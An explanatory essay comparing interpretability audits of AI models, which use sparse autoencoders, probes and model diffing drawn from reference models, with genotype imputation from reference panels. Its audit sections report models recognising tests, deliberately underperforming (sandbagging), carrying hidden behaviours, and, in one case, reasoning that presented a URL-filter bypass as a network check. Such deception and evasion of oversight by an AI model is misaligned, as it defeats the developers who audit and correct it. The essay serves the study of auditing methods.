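# How the Choice of Reference Models Biases Interpretability Audits of New Models

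## How an audit reads a new model with features learned from other models

In an interpretability audit, auditors inspect the numbers inside an AI model, often before release, for signs of behaviour that tests of its answers might miss. They look for dishonesty, hidden objectives, or signs that the model is treating a situation as a test. They may interpret the new model (the target) using concepts that researchers catalogued in older models, or judge it by how it differs from one of those models. The older models used in either way make up the reference set, and what they lack can distort the findings. Geneticists face a similar problem when they infer missing stretches of a person's genome from a panel of sequenced genomes that includes few from that person's population.

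### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers, and revises that vector layer by layer. An activation is the vector at one layer for one position in the text. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study, an activation has 768 numbers, and each number rarely means anything on its own.

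Most current methods assume that a model represents a concept as a direction, called a feature, in this space of activations. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. For example, if a model has a direction for French text, its activations on French text should have a large component along that direction. Many experiments support the hypothesis, but nobody has shown that it holds for every concept a model uses.

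A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 perpendicular directions. Networks seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at the same time, but an auditor cannot read features off the raw coordinates and needs a tool to separate them.

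### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, use a common version with two steps, encoding and reconstruction:

```
z = TopK( ReLU( E(x − b) + c ) )
x̂ = D z + b
```

Here x is the activation, and b and c are learned offsets. The encoder matrix E gives every feature a score, ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one feature's direction. Multiplying D by the surviving scores z and adding b gives the reconstruction x̂. Without a preset list of concepts to find, training adjusts E, D, b and c to make x̂ close to x over a large body of text, with an extra term to revive features that have stopped firing.

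Dictionaries are much wider than the activations they describe. The standard dictionary for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features, about 32 times the model's width, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of that model on a single grammatical task.

Suppose, in a toy example, that each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features: "cooking" in the direction (1, 0), "contracts" in the direction (0, 1) and "threats" in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, has zero offsets and keeps only the highest-scoring feature (k = 1). For the activation (3, 5), "cooking" scores 3, "contracts" scores 5 and "threats" scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. The encoder therefore keeps "threats", and the reconstruction is 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64), with a squared error of 0.36.

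To judge whether 0.36 is small, researchers compare it with how much activations vary in the first place. Explained variance is the share of that variation that the reconstruction reproduces:

```
explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²
```

The sums run over many activations, and x̄ is their average. If the average in the toy case is (1, 1), the squared distance from it to this one activation is 20, and the reconstruction explains 1 − 0.36/20, or 98.2%.

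If the dictionary came from models without the "threats" feature, the best single match would be "contracts". The reconstruction would be (0, 5) and explained variance would drop to 55%, a fit poor enough for an auditor to notice. But if the dictionary can use two features at once, 3 parts "cooking" plus 5 parts "contracts" reproduce the activation exactly. Explained variance is then 100%, even though "threats" is missing from the list of active features. A borrowed dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well and still lack a feature, so its reconstruction score is not enough to certify it.

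Even a dedicated dictionary, one fitted to a single model, reconstructs that model's activations imperfectly. Ognev and colleagues trained one for each of four models with about a billion parameters, and explained variance ranged from 0.807 to 0.868. When they replaced the original activations with the reconstructions, the models kept, on average, about 96% of the predictive benefit that the original activations had over a constant average vector. Some of the unexplained variance evidently matters little for predicting the next token. It could still matter for an audit, since a feature that is active once in a million tokens barely affects either score.

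### From a list of features to a finding

A dictionary starts out as thousands of unnamed directions. To label them, auditors collect the passages on which each feature is most active and usually have a language model write a short description. Wu and Che (2026, *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*) treat these descriptions as hypotheses to check against fresh examples, altered prompts and interventions on the model. That seems right, because a label that fits the twenty strongest passages can be wrong about the other passages that activate the feature.

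Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025), the report on testing published with the model, describes the whole sequence. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot taken during post-training, the later phase of training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. It then ran an early snapshot and the final model on several sets of prompts and ranked features by how much their average activation changed between the two.

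Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had grown most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct. One, labeled "fake or suspicious content", ranked first on two of the sets. Anthropic saw minimal change on ordinary documents of the kind used in early training, so the features had not become more active everywhere. This pattern suggested that the model had come to represent the misconduct scenarios as tests.

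To test whether a feature affects the model's behavior or is merely active, auditors use steering. While the model is running, they add a multiple of the feature's direction to its activations, or subtract it, and observe how the output changes. Anthropic subtracted these features and other suspect directions, one at a time, on 100 tempting scenarios. Without steering, the model said it was being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Subtracting any of the directions made it say so less often, and subtracting some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of cases. Ten randomly chosen features, subtracted at the same strength, produced smaller drops in talk of testing and no misconduct. This control makes the result persuasive, because any strong enough steering can disrupt a model. Anthropic tuned the steering strength by hand, so the exact percentages deserve less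 weight than the contrast with the random features.

### Why auditors borrow

Training a dictionary takes a great deal of text and computation, and labelling its features can take as much effort as training it. Ognev and colleagues point to Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of dictionaries for its Gemma models, which has millions of features that need automatic descriptions. None of this work carries over to the next model on its own.

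The effort of training SAEs already affects which methods auditors use. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team trying to identify deliberately underperforming models left SAEs out because training them for each model "would have taken significant time and effort". A later analysis using features and automatic labels from the interpretability company Goodfire found features for programming errors, hedging and refusal in two of the underperforming models. The researchers call this weak evidence and remain divided on whether it would have helped.

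*AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, used an existing feature dictionary and trained nothing on the target models. Its auditing agent received features from Goodfire's dictionary for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, together with the existing labels. The benchmark ran each target on 50 prompts, kept the 50 strongest features at every token, and used a second model to remove those that were merely syntactic or formed no coherent group. However, a dictionary fitted to the ordinary model may have no feature for whatever the hidden behaviour added, and the filters can discard an odd-looking feature that was the only trace of that behaviour.

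### Where the reference set enters, and what can go wrong

An audit can read a new model most directly through a dictionary of features learned from other models. Wu and Che trained one on four models from different developers, labelled it once, and then fitted a fifth model to it. Ognev and colleagues built a shared dictionary with an encoder and decoder for each model.

Auditors can also borrow a tool that reads activations without a dictionary. A probe is a small classifier, often a single direction, that researchers train to detect one property, such as dishonesty. A text interpreter describes an activation in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one made of two language models. The first turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to recover the activation from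 the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activation matches the original. Both models start as copies of the target, so the target is its own reference. The interpreter becomes an outside reference only when someone applies it to a different model after training.

The remaining route is direct comparison, or model diffing, where the auditor asks what the target has that another model lacks. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did this across model families with crosscoders, sparse autoencoders trained jointly on two models. Anthropic used a simpler comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that needs no features. It took the scores (logits) that the target and an older model gave to each possible next token and exaggerated the difference:

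```
amplified = target + α (target − older)
```

Setting α = 0 gives the target, α = −1 gives the older model, and α = 1 gives a caricature that exaggerates whatever changed. The caricature was quicker to call a scenario a test. It was also blunter than the target, whether the older model was an early snapshot or the previous release, Claude Sonnet 4, so the bluntness is less likely to be a result of using one particular reference.

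Each route is prone to different errors. A borrowed dictionary, probe or interpreter can cause an omission, where the auditor fails to report a feature of the target because the tool has no entry or direction for it. It can also cause a misattribution, where the report gives the target's feature the label of a different reference feature, as when "threats" was reported as "contracts" in the toy case. A comparison can produce a false shared feature, which the method attributes to both models although only one has it, or a false exclusive feature, which it attributes to one model although both have it.

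Jiralerspong and Bricken found that ordinary crosscoders are biased towards shared features. They also found that a design that reserves part of the dictionary for each model recovers more of the real differences in synthetic data, but generally raises more false alarms. They argue that this is a good trade in a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking a false alarm. That is true if auditors have time for the extra checks. But accepting more false alarms does not help find a trait that every reference model shares with the target. Wu and Che concede that such a trait will look normal even if it is undesirable.

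### What developers do

Anthropic's published audits have used references closely related to the model being audited. The dictionary for Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from one snapshot of the model's own training, and Anthropic checked that reconstruction error and sparsity (how few features are active at once) stayed stable on other snapshots. It makes sense to check both because the missing feature in the toy case caused no reconstruction error, but two features had to be active in place of one. Since both measures are averages, they can still miss a rare feature that formed late in training.

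In February 2026, Anthropic experimented on Claude Opus 4.6 with SAE features, attribution graphs (which trace how features influence one another), and activation oracles (language models that answer questions about activations). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used their text interpreter in the model's pre-release audit.

By the summer, the emphasis had moved to probes and text interpreters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes running probes on every transcript during most of post-training. A Claude-based investigator used a text interpreter on the suspicious transcripts. In one case, the model's visible reasoning presented a web request as a network check, but the interpreter's description was "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". Anthropic warns that the interpreter can invent such descriptions, and it compared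 them with probes for one important question.

That question was grader awareness, meaning internal signs that the model expects something to score its work. The text interpreter and the probes both detected it in some coding environments, but Anthropic could not measure it with its SAE dictionaries. Anthropic suggests that either the dictionaries lacked the relevant features or its method of interpreting them was inadequate. If the features were missing, this is an omission that Anthropic does not trace to any change of model family. An auditor who blames a borrowed dictionary for missing a feature therefore needs to check whether a dedicated one would have found it.

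Even these audits often examine a version other than the final model. Anthropic ran the grader-awareness analysis on a different version of Mythos 5 and cautions that the final model could give significantly different results. In Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, all the activations in the text-interpreter analysis come from an early snapshot. A passage from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, quoted in *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, describes probes that identify refusals in capability tests but doesn't name the model OpenAI trained them on.

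Neither of Anthropic's two summer cards describes a dictionary, probe or text interpreter taken from a different model family. This suggests that borrowing such tools across families is still mainly a research practice. The experiments on it use open models with roughly one to twenty billion parameters.

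## Why genotype imputation is less accurate for underrepresented populations

Geneticists have relied on borrowed references since the mid-2000s, and unlike auditors of AI models, they can often check the results against the truth. Finding variants linked to a disease requires genetic data from tens of thousands of people. Sequencing a whole genome costs about $500 to $1,000, while genotyping, which reads only selected positions, costs about $100 (Lewis, *Filling in genomic blanks for disease studies works better for some groups*, 2024). Most studies therefore genotype their participants and infer other positions from a reference panel of fully sequenced people, a step called imputation.

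Imputation supplies most of the data in such a study. A genotyping array typically reads several hundred thousand positions. The reference panel from TOPMed, a US sequencing programme, covers 308 million variants in 97,256 people, according to *Sequencing of 53,831 diverse genomes from the NHLBI TOPMed Program* by Taliun, Harris and colleagues (2021).

### Copying missing alleles from the panel

People have two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent, and imputation software treats each copy separately. Most variable sites have only two versions (alleles), so geneticists can write a chromosome as a row of zeros and ones.

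When a parent's body makes egg or sperm cells, the two copies of each chromosome exchange segments in a process called recombination. After many generations, every chromosome is a patchwork of ancestral segments, and two people who inherited the same segment share the variants on it, apart from recent mutations. In *Modeling Linkage Disequilibrium and Identifying Recombination Hotspots Using Single-Nucleotide Polymorphism Data*, Li and Stephens (2003) built on this with a statistical model that treats each new chromosome as an imperfect mosaic of chromosomes already observed. They used it to estimate how often recombination occurs along the genome. Developers of imputation software adopted the model because a copied segment also includes the sites that the genotyping array did not measure.

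The software moves along the target chromosome from one measured site to the next, and assumes that at each site the target copies one of K panel chromosomes. *An average-case sublinear forward algorithm for the haploid Li and Stephens model* sets out the probabilities, which in simplified form are:

```
keep copying the same chromosome         1 − (K − 1)ρ
switch to any one other chromosome       ρ
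target's allele differs from the copy    μ
```

A switch stands for an old recombination and a difference for a mutation. Nobody can observe which chromosome the target "copied", so the software weighs all the possible mosaics and calculates, for each site, the probability that each panel chromosome is the source. It then imputes a missing allele as a weighted average called the dosage, as Dekeyser, Génin and Herzig explain in *Opening the Black Box of Imputation Software* (2023):

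```
dosage = Σ (probability that chromosome k is the source) × (allele on chromosome k)
```

Suppose the panel has three chromosomes, and the array reads sites 1, 3, 4 and 6 of the target:

```
site       1   2   3   4   5   6
panel A    0   1   0   0   0   1
panel B    1   0   1   1   0   0
panel C    1   0   1   0   0   0
target     0   ?   0   1   ?   0
truth      0   1   0   1   1   0
```

With ρ = 0.05 and μ = 0.01, the most probable mosaic copies A at sites 1 and 3, then switches to B for sites 4 and 6. At site 2, the probability that A is the source is about 99%. A has a 1 there, so the dosage is 0.99, close to the true value of 1. At site 5, A, B and C all have a 0, so the weighted average gives a dosage of exactly 0 whatever the weights, although the true value is 1.

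We now add a fourth chromosome, D, to the panel. It comes from someone in the target's own population, carries the variant, and matches the target at all six sites. With the same target, ρ and μ, D becomes the most probable source and the dosage at site 5 rises to 0.85.

A panel can also add a variant that the target lacks. If B had a 1 at site 5 and the target had a 0, the three-chromosome panel would give a dosage of 0.95. Omitted variants are harder to notice than added ones, because a panel normally lists only sites where its own members vary. If nobody in the panel has the variant, site 5 is missing from the output.

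### Estimated and true accuracy

A study that imputes millions of sites can't check them one by one, so the software gives each site a quality score. In the popular program Minimac the score is Rsq. Shi, Tanikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Genotype imputation accuracy and the quality metrics of the minor ancestry*, set it beside the true squared correlation, r²:

```
Rsq = Var(y) / (p(1 − p))
r²  = Cov(x, y)² / (Var(x) Var(y))
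```

Here y is the imputed dosage on each chromosome, p is the frequency of the allele in the imputed data, and x is the true allele. Only r² contains x. Rsq compares the spread of the dosages with the spread expected of real alleles with frequency p. When the software imputes every allele with high confidence, all the dosages are close to 0 or 1 and Rsq is close to 1. Rsq falls as confidence drops, because the dosages shrink towards the average.

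Rsq therefore measures confidence, and it equals accuracy only if that confidence is justified. For example, if five of ten chromosomes have the variant, the software might give a dosage of 1 to four of those five and to one chromosome that lacks the variant, and 0 to the rest. The dosages have a variance of 0.25 and p(1 − p) is also 0.25, so Rsq is 1, the maximum. But two of the ten imputed alleles are wrong, and r² is only 0.36.

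The statistical power of a test on an imputed variant depends on r². At an r² of 0.4, a test on 1,000 people has roughly the same power as a test on 400 people with known genotypes. Most studies have no sequenced genomes for their participants, so researchers filter variants by Rsq and assume that it tracks r².

### The gap between populations

Cahoon, Rui and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test, published as *Imputation accuracy across global human populations* in the American Journal of Human Genetics. They collected genotyping data on more than 43,000 people in 123 populations and imputed all of it with the TOPMed panel. Because accuracy depends partly on how many sites an array reads, the researchers compared each population with a European control group of the same size from UK10K, a British sequencing project, and kept only the control sites that the population's own array had measured.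 Some of those sites were missing from UK10K, so the controls had the same number of measured sites or fewer, which should make the accuracy gap look smaller than it is.

For variants with a frequency of 1–5%, mean Rsq was 0.79 in 1,061 Saudi Arabians, 0.78 in 1,264 Vietnamese, 0.76 in 2,435 Thais and 0.62 in 776 Papua New Guineans, compared with 0.90 to 0.93 in matched European controls. The October 2023 preprint by Cahoon and colleagues also reports regional averages for East, Southeast, Central and South Asia, the Middle East, Siberia, Oceania and Polynesia, where Rsq was 6.5% to 42% lower than in the controls. The pattern was similar but milder for variants with a frequency above 5%.

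Outside Africa and Latin America, Rsq fell as genetic distance from Europeans increased. Many African populations are also far from Europeans, yet their Rsq was close to that of the controls, probably because TOPMed includes many African Americans, whose African ancestry is mostly West African. Genetic distance from Europeans therefore matters mainly because populations far from Europeans are usually also far from the people in the panel.

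Broad population labels can hide how poorly a reference panel covers some groups within them. South Africans had an Rsq 0.28 below their controls even for variants of 5–50% frequency, presumably because West African genomes don't represent southern African ones well. Native Hawaiians with especially high Polynesian ancestry scored about 0.1 lower than randomly sampled Native Hawaiians.

The matched controls rule out sample size and array design as explanations, but this comparison can't isolate the panel completely. Some populations are harder to impute from any panel. Roshyara and Scholz (2015), in *Impact of genetic similarity on imputation accuracy*, came closer to isolating it by imputing the same people with different panels. They took 40 people from each of 20 populations, hid 457 reliably measured common variants on chromosome 22, and imputed them with four panels: European, Nigerian,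 East Asian and Mexican. They then related accuracy to a measure of genetic distance that needs only allele frequencies:

```
G_ST = Σ (p₁ − p₂)² / Σ 2p̄(1 − p̄)
```

The sums run over sites, p₁ and p₂ are the frequencies of an allele in the two populations, and p̄ is their average. The share of well-imputed genotypes fell almost linearly as G_ST rose, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.95 in three programs. The correlation was weaker for variants with frequencies below 5%.

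African Americans were an exception, because their accuracy was lower than their distance from the panel predicted, even with the closest panel. Roshyara and Scholz attribute this to the more varied chromosomes of African populations, in which neighbouring sites are less correlated and each measured site therefore gives less information about the sites around it. Anyone who blames a panel for a poor result therefore needs some idea of how well a good panel would have done.

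### Why the quality estimate is itself biased

All the figures from the 123 populations are Rsq values, which describe confidence. For a few populations, Cahoon and colleagues also had sequenced genomes and could calculate r². In their preprint, they compared 2,269 African Americans with 155 Europeans on variants of 10–50% frequency. At an Rsq of 0.5, the expected r² was 0.42 for the Europeans and 0.23 for the African Americans, so a variant with that score had 45% less statistical power in the African Americans. The researchers also found excess inflation of Rsq in other non-European groups, so the true gap between populations is probably wider than the gap in Rsq.

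Filtering by Rsq then discards variants with low Rsq and keeps poorly imputed ones whose Rsq is inflated. Charleston Chiang, the study's senior author, told Lewis that diverse populations end up with "more errors and more holes".

Shi and colleagues traced much of the inflation to the switching rate, the counterpart of ρ in the example. In a panel with thousands of closely related people, the software needs few switches to build one member from the others, so it estimates a low rate. That rate suits the panel's majority, but for a minority it makes the software choose a single panel chromosome where several are plausible. This moves the dosages towards 0 and 1, which raises Rsq.

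Shi and colleagues demonstrated this by changing only the panel. They imputed genotypes for the same 100 Europeans each time and hid measured sites on chromosome 19 to find the true accuracy. The first panel contained 403 other Europeans. They then added East Asians in steps until the panel had 4,163 people, fewer than 10% of them European. For variants of 1–5% frequency, mean Rsq rose from 0.679 to 0.788 while true r² fell from 0.750 to 0.732. The number of variants with an Rsq above 0.7 grew from 163,468 to 200,161, but only 521 of these were missing from the European part of the panel.

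In this experiment the panel reduced accuracy only slightly, but made it harder for the researchers to tell which results to trust. Roshyara and Scholz found the same problem with older software. At a given quality score, genotypes imputed from a mismatched panel were less accurate than those imputed from a matched one.

Geneticists have tried to correct the Rsq score by using cohorts with known genotypes to learn how it relates to true accuracy. *MagicalRsq-X* (2024) reports that its recalibrated score improved the squared correlation with true accuracy by 7.3–14.4%. But how well the recalibration works depends largely on the genetic distance between the new cohort and the training cohort, so the corrected score can also be less reliable for populations unlike those it was trained on.

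### Panel size against panel match

Imputation copies from the chromosomes in a reference panel, so it works better when the panel is larger and closer in ancestry to the people being studied. TOPMed improved on earlier panels in both respects for people of African ancestry. For variants with a frequency of 0.1% in that group, average imputation quality rose from about 0.17 to 0.96. Taliun and colleagues found similar gains in every ancestry they considered except South Asian.

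Where match and size pull apart, match can matter more. Mauleekoonphairoj, Tongsima and colleagues (2023), in *A diverse ancestrally-matched reference panel increases genotype imputation accuracy*, imputed 412 Thai people with four panels and checked the results by sequencing the same people:

| Panel | People in panel | Median share of genotypes correct | r² for variants below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
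| GenomeAsia | 1,739 | 0.974 | 0.275 |
| 1000 Genomes | 2,504 | 0.964 | 0.228 |
| TOPMed | 97,256 | 0.945 | 0.200 |
| Haplotype Reference Consortium | 32,488 | 0.931 | 0.184 |

GenomeAsia is the smallest panel and has only two Thai members, but it covers 219 population groups across Asia. TOPMed was more accurate for participants with more Han Chinese ancestry, which its East Asian members represent better. It also supplied the most variants that passed a strict filter (Rsq above 0.8), with 7 million compared to GenomeAsia's 5.1 million. After that filter, the gap in median accuracy was smaller, with TOPMed at 0.974 and GenomeAsia at 0.987. A researcher who wants broad coverage and filters strictly might still choose TOPMed.

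The choice of panel also changed which genetic signals the study detected. All the participants came from a cohort assembled to study Brugada syndrome, a heart rhythm disorder, and sequencing data showed three signals associated with the disorder. Mauleekoonphairoj and colleagues recovered all three with GenomeAsia, but with each of the other panels they missed one, on chromosome 6. That signal had barely passed the significance threshold in the sequencing data, so a small loss of accuracy was enough to hide it.

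Rare variants in the gene SCN5A can cause the syndrome. In the same study, imputation produced six such variants with TOPMed, two with 1000 Genomes and one with each of the other panels, but sequencing showed that all of them were false. Their quality scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.71, so a commonly used cutoff of 0.3 would not have excluded any of them.

Shi and colleagues found a similar ordering in Japan. They imputed genotypes for about 180,000 Japanese people and checked the results in 993 for whom they had genome sequences. Among variants that all their panels covered, average true accuracy was lower with TOPMed, which has 1,184 East Asian members, than with a panel of 3,541 people that included 1,541 East Asians. The evidence from India is weaker. *Genome‐wide study links cardiometabolic factors to cognition via APOA4‐APOA5‐ZPR1‐BUD13 and other loci* describes a panel of 1,297 Indians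 and other South Asians that outperformed TOPMed on both rare and common variants. But one of its checks compares allele frequencies with those of South Asians from 1000 Genomes, which also supplied 601 of the panel's members.

Panel size still matters. *Boosting the Power of Rare Variant Association Studies by Imputation* compared two sets of imputed data with sequencing data from 150,119 people. Imputation with TOPMed was more accurate than imputation with a combined Haplotype Reference Consortium and UK10K panel for White, Asian and African participants. But TOPMed was also more diverse than the combined panel, which was mostly European, so its larger size may not fully explain the difference.

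#### Does it help to add distant populations?

A reference panel can also match the target population too narrowly. *Genotype-imputation accuracy across worldwide human populations* (2009) tested mixtures of early panels on 29 populations, and for most populations the best mixture drew on at least two panels. *The NBDC-DDBJ imputation server facilitates the use of controlled access reference panel* (Hachiya, Ishii and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that panels with people from around the world were more accurate for Japanese targets than panels with only East Asians.

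That test used ten people and one chromosome. More importantly, each East Asian panel was a subset of the diverse panel it was compared with (504 of 2,504 people, and 1,541 of 3,541). The test therefore shows a gain from adding distant genomes to close ones. It doesn't contradict the Thai result, because it didn't measure the effect of replacing close genomes with distant ones.

Shi and colleagues found that the gain from adding distant genomes disappears once the panel includes many people matched to the target population. With 3,256 Japanese people in the panel, adding all 2,504 people from 1000 Genomes lowered true r² by less than 0.01, and slightly fewer variants passed the quality filter, so they recommend a purely Japanese panel at that size. Small panels don't always benefit from distant genomes either. In their other experiment, adding East Asians to a group of 403 Europeans didn't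 help.

The results may be mixed partly because distant genomes improve accuracy at some sites and reduce it at others. Dekeyser and colleagues investigated this by adding artificial variants to a panel, each marking one continental group, to see which groups the software copied from when imputing the genotypes of 221 people of African Caribbean, African American and Mexican American background. The software copied a little from every continent. Limiting each person's panel to groups that made up more than 1% of that person's estimated ancestry improved accuracy for most people but reduced it slightly for rare variants.

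Accuracy fell noticeably for 14 Mexican Americans, all among the 20 whose restricted panel left out African genomes, so even ancestry below the 1% cutoff seems to have mattered. Diverse panels also produced false positives, rare alleles that the person did not have. *Assessment of genotype imputation performance using 1000 Genomes* found the same problem in African American data. Adding distant populations lowered average quality in most programs, entirely because of low-frequency variants at sites that did not vary in the closer panels.

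Researchers can also keep the panels separate, impute with each, and combine the dosages, giving more weight to the panel that is more accurate at measured sites. Cahoon and colleagues tried this with TOPMed and a panel of 1,496 Taiwanese. For variants of 1–5% frequency, mean Rsq fell from 0.79 to 0.75 in Vietnamese, 0.68 to 0.64 in Filipinos and 0.76 to 0.75 in Pakistanis. It rose only in the Taiwanese, from 0.73 to 0.74. Cahoon and colleagues point to the difference in panel size: TOPMed has about 65 times as many people, and only 7% of TOPMed's variants also occur in the Taiwanese panel.

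This negative result is less reliable because it depends on Rsq, the imputation software's own estimate of its accuracy. If the software overestimates its accuracy for East Asians when it uses TOPMed, as Shi and colleagues found, combining TOPMed with a better-matched panel could lower Rsq by reducing that overestimate, even if true accuracy stayed the same or improved. Only a comparison with sequenced genomes could show how combining the panels affects true accuracy.

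How much these errors matter also depends on what the imputed genotypes are used for. *The predictive capacity of polygenic risk scores for disease risk* used panels of equal size (350 people each) from different parts of the world to study scores that add up the effects of many variants. Tailoring the panel to the target population only moderately affected how well those scores predicted disease. Errors in single variants can partly cancel when many effects are added together, but not when the search is for one rare variant.

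### Where the analogy with model audits holds and fails

Genotype imputation and auditing with a borrowed dictionary are most alike in that both describe a target using parts taken from a reference. In the example, no choice of weights could produce a variant that every panel chromosome lacked, and the borrowed dictionary that lacked a "threats" feature had the same limit. Both methods substitute the nearest available part, so an omission can look like an ordinary result. This similarity follows from how the methods work and doesn't depend on evidence from genetics.

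Tests on held-out AI models could also follow the design of the genetic experiments. Roshyara and Scholz kept the target people fixed and swapped the panel, and Mauleekoonphairoj and colleagues compared the findings with sequencing. It would be unwise to carry over the numbers, however, because geneticists can fit a line through dozens of combinations of population and panel, whereas Wu and Che's dictionary came from only four models, and there is no established equivalent of G_ST for measuring a new model's distance from them.

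Imputation software can compare alleles directly because genomes share coordinates. In the example, site 5 is the same place in every person. But the fifth number in one model's activation has no particular relation to the fifth number in a separately trained model's activation, even if both have 768 numbers. Auditors first have to learn a mapping between the two models. This adds a source of error that imputation doesn't have, and a poor result may be due to the mapping even when the reference set contains the right feature.

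Shared ancestry justifies copying segments from a reference genome. Li and Stephens interpret each copied segment as a sign of a recent common ancestor, and because people inherit segments whole, a match at measured sites is evidence about the unmeasured sites between them. Separately trained models have no such ancestor. Any features they share probably come from learning from similar data for similar tasks, so agreement on a hundred features is weaker evidence about the next one. A fine-tuned model is a partial exception because it starts from its base model's weights, but the features that most interest an auditor may be the ones that fine-tuning added.

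An auditor with access to a model's internals can record every activation on any text, whereas a geneticist doesn't know a genotyped person's missing alleles until someone pays for sequencing. Explained variance therefore compares a reconstruction with real measurements, which Rsq does not. An auditor with full access can also train a dictionary specifically for the target model, which is the closest equivalent to sequencing the person.

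A dedicated dictionary is a much less reliable standard than sequencing. When Taliun and colleagues sequenced the same people twice, the two readings agreed on 99.95% of single-letter variants. A dedicated dictionary leaves part of the activations unexplained. Building one also requires determining which features exist, whereas sequencing only requires identifying the allele at a known site. If a borrowed dictionary and a dedicated one give different results for a feature, the auditor still has to find out which is right.

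## How features and tools are carried from reference models to a new model

Auditors map one model's coordinates to another's by running the same texts through both and fitting a translation that makes their activations agree. Before anyone examines a finding, the reference models have already helped determine which texts serve as examples, which features can be active, and what the target's activations should resemble.

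Two methods from 2026 make these effects fairly easy to follow. SharedSAE builds a shared dictionary, and the Universal Activation Bus builds a shared space without one.

### Matching texts across tokenizers

Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on four small base models (raw text predictors): Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each has its own tokenizer, so one may keep "1989" as one token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The method therefore goes through the four token sequences in parallel, lengthening the shortest stretch until all four cover the same text. It then takes each model's activation at the last token of its stretch.

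On English web text, 93% of the matches needed only one token per model. Matching failed in nine of about 11,500 passages. Seven of these involved Khmer, Lao or Hebrew script, which some tokenizers split into fragments smaller than a letter, and two involved long strings of digits.

Losing nine passages doesn't matter for an English dictionary, but the matching rule could matter a lot for other languages. A match requires all the reference models to agree, so one model with a poor tokenizer for Khmer is enough to remove Khmer text from the training data of all four. Ognev and colleagues worked only with English and did not test this.

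### Voting on which features are active

Each model m has its own encoder E_m and decoder D_m, and all four share a numbered list of 32,768 features. The encoder gives every feature a score, and the scores of the four models together decide which 128 features stay active:

```
a_m = ReLU( E_m (x_m − b_m) + c_m )
I   = TopK( Σ_m a_m / ‖a_m‖ )
x̂_m = D_m (a_m, keeping only the features in I) + b_m
```

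Feature 500, for example, has a different direction in each model (column 500 of each D_m) but the same number and description in all of them. Dividing by ‖a_m‖, the norm of a model's list of scores, gives each model equal weight.

Without that division, the result depends on each model's typical activation size, which differs by three orders of magnitude among these models. In a trial with raw scores, Gemma accounted for 93% of the vote, Qwen3 for 7%, and Llama and OLMo for almost none. Gemma's reconstructions then kept about 96% of the variance explained by its dedicated dictionary, compared with 90–92% for the other three models.

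Giving each model an equal vote raised the average only from 91.9% to 93.0% and left the training loss unchanged. A developer watching those two numbers would have had little reason to suspect that one model's scores had determined which features were chosen for all four.

Some older methods have a more visible problem with Gemma. Ognev and colleagues retrained three of them on the same texts: a crosscoder and two shared dictionaries from research on image and multimodal models, USAE and SPARC. USAE encodes each batch with one randomly chosen model and reconstructs every model's activations from the result. SPARC adds up the models' scores without balancing them. The table gives explained variance on held-out text, with each model selecting its own features in SharedSAE and SPARC.

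| Method | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 | OLMo 2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated dictionaries | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.868 |
| SharedSAE | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.821 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.787 |
| SPARC | 0.747 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.251 |
| Crosscoder | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.233 |

Gemma is the easiest of the four models to reconstruct with a dedicated dictionary and by far the hardest with SPARC or the crosscoder, so the poor reconstruction comes from sharing a dictionary across models. SPARC's average of 0.613 is not representative of any of the four models. The models' votes in SPARC were nearly equal, so unequal voting did not cause the problem. When Gemma's encoder selected features alone, it used only 7,719 of them, compared with roughly 23,000 to 31,000 for the other models.

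### Making features interchangeable

Nothing so far ensures that feature 500 stands for the same thing in Qwen3 and in Llama. SharedSAE adds a second requirement during training, cross-reconstruction, in which one model's scores must also work in another model's decoder:

```
own error    =  x_m  compared with  D_m (a_m on I) + b_m
cross error  =  x_n  compared with  D_n (rescaled a_m on I) + b_n,   n ≠ m
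loss         =  average own error + average cross error + a term for unused features
```

The method takes the scores from Qwen3, adjusts their overall size, passes them through Llama's decoder, and compares the result with Llama's real activation on the same text. In a shorter trial run, this cross-reconstruction explained 60% of the variance when the loss included the cross error and 4% when it did not. The models' reconstructions of their own activations hardly changed, at 94.5% of dedicated quality with the term and 94.3% without it. Features can therefore explain much of the variance in each model's own activations while having little in common across the models except their number.

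Cross-reconstruction also favours features that all the reference models share. A feature found in only one of them doesn't reduce the error in the other three, so training is less likely to give it a dictionary entry. Ognev and colleagues searched for features that respond in a single model and confirmed only 24, 21 of them in Gemma. The four models may have very similar features, or the training objective may have discouraged model-specific ones, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

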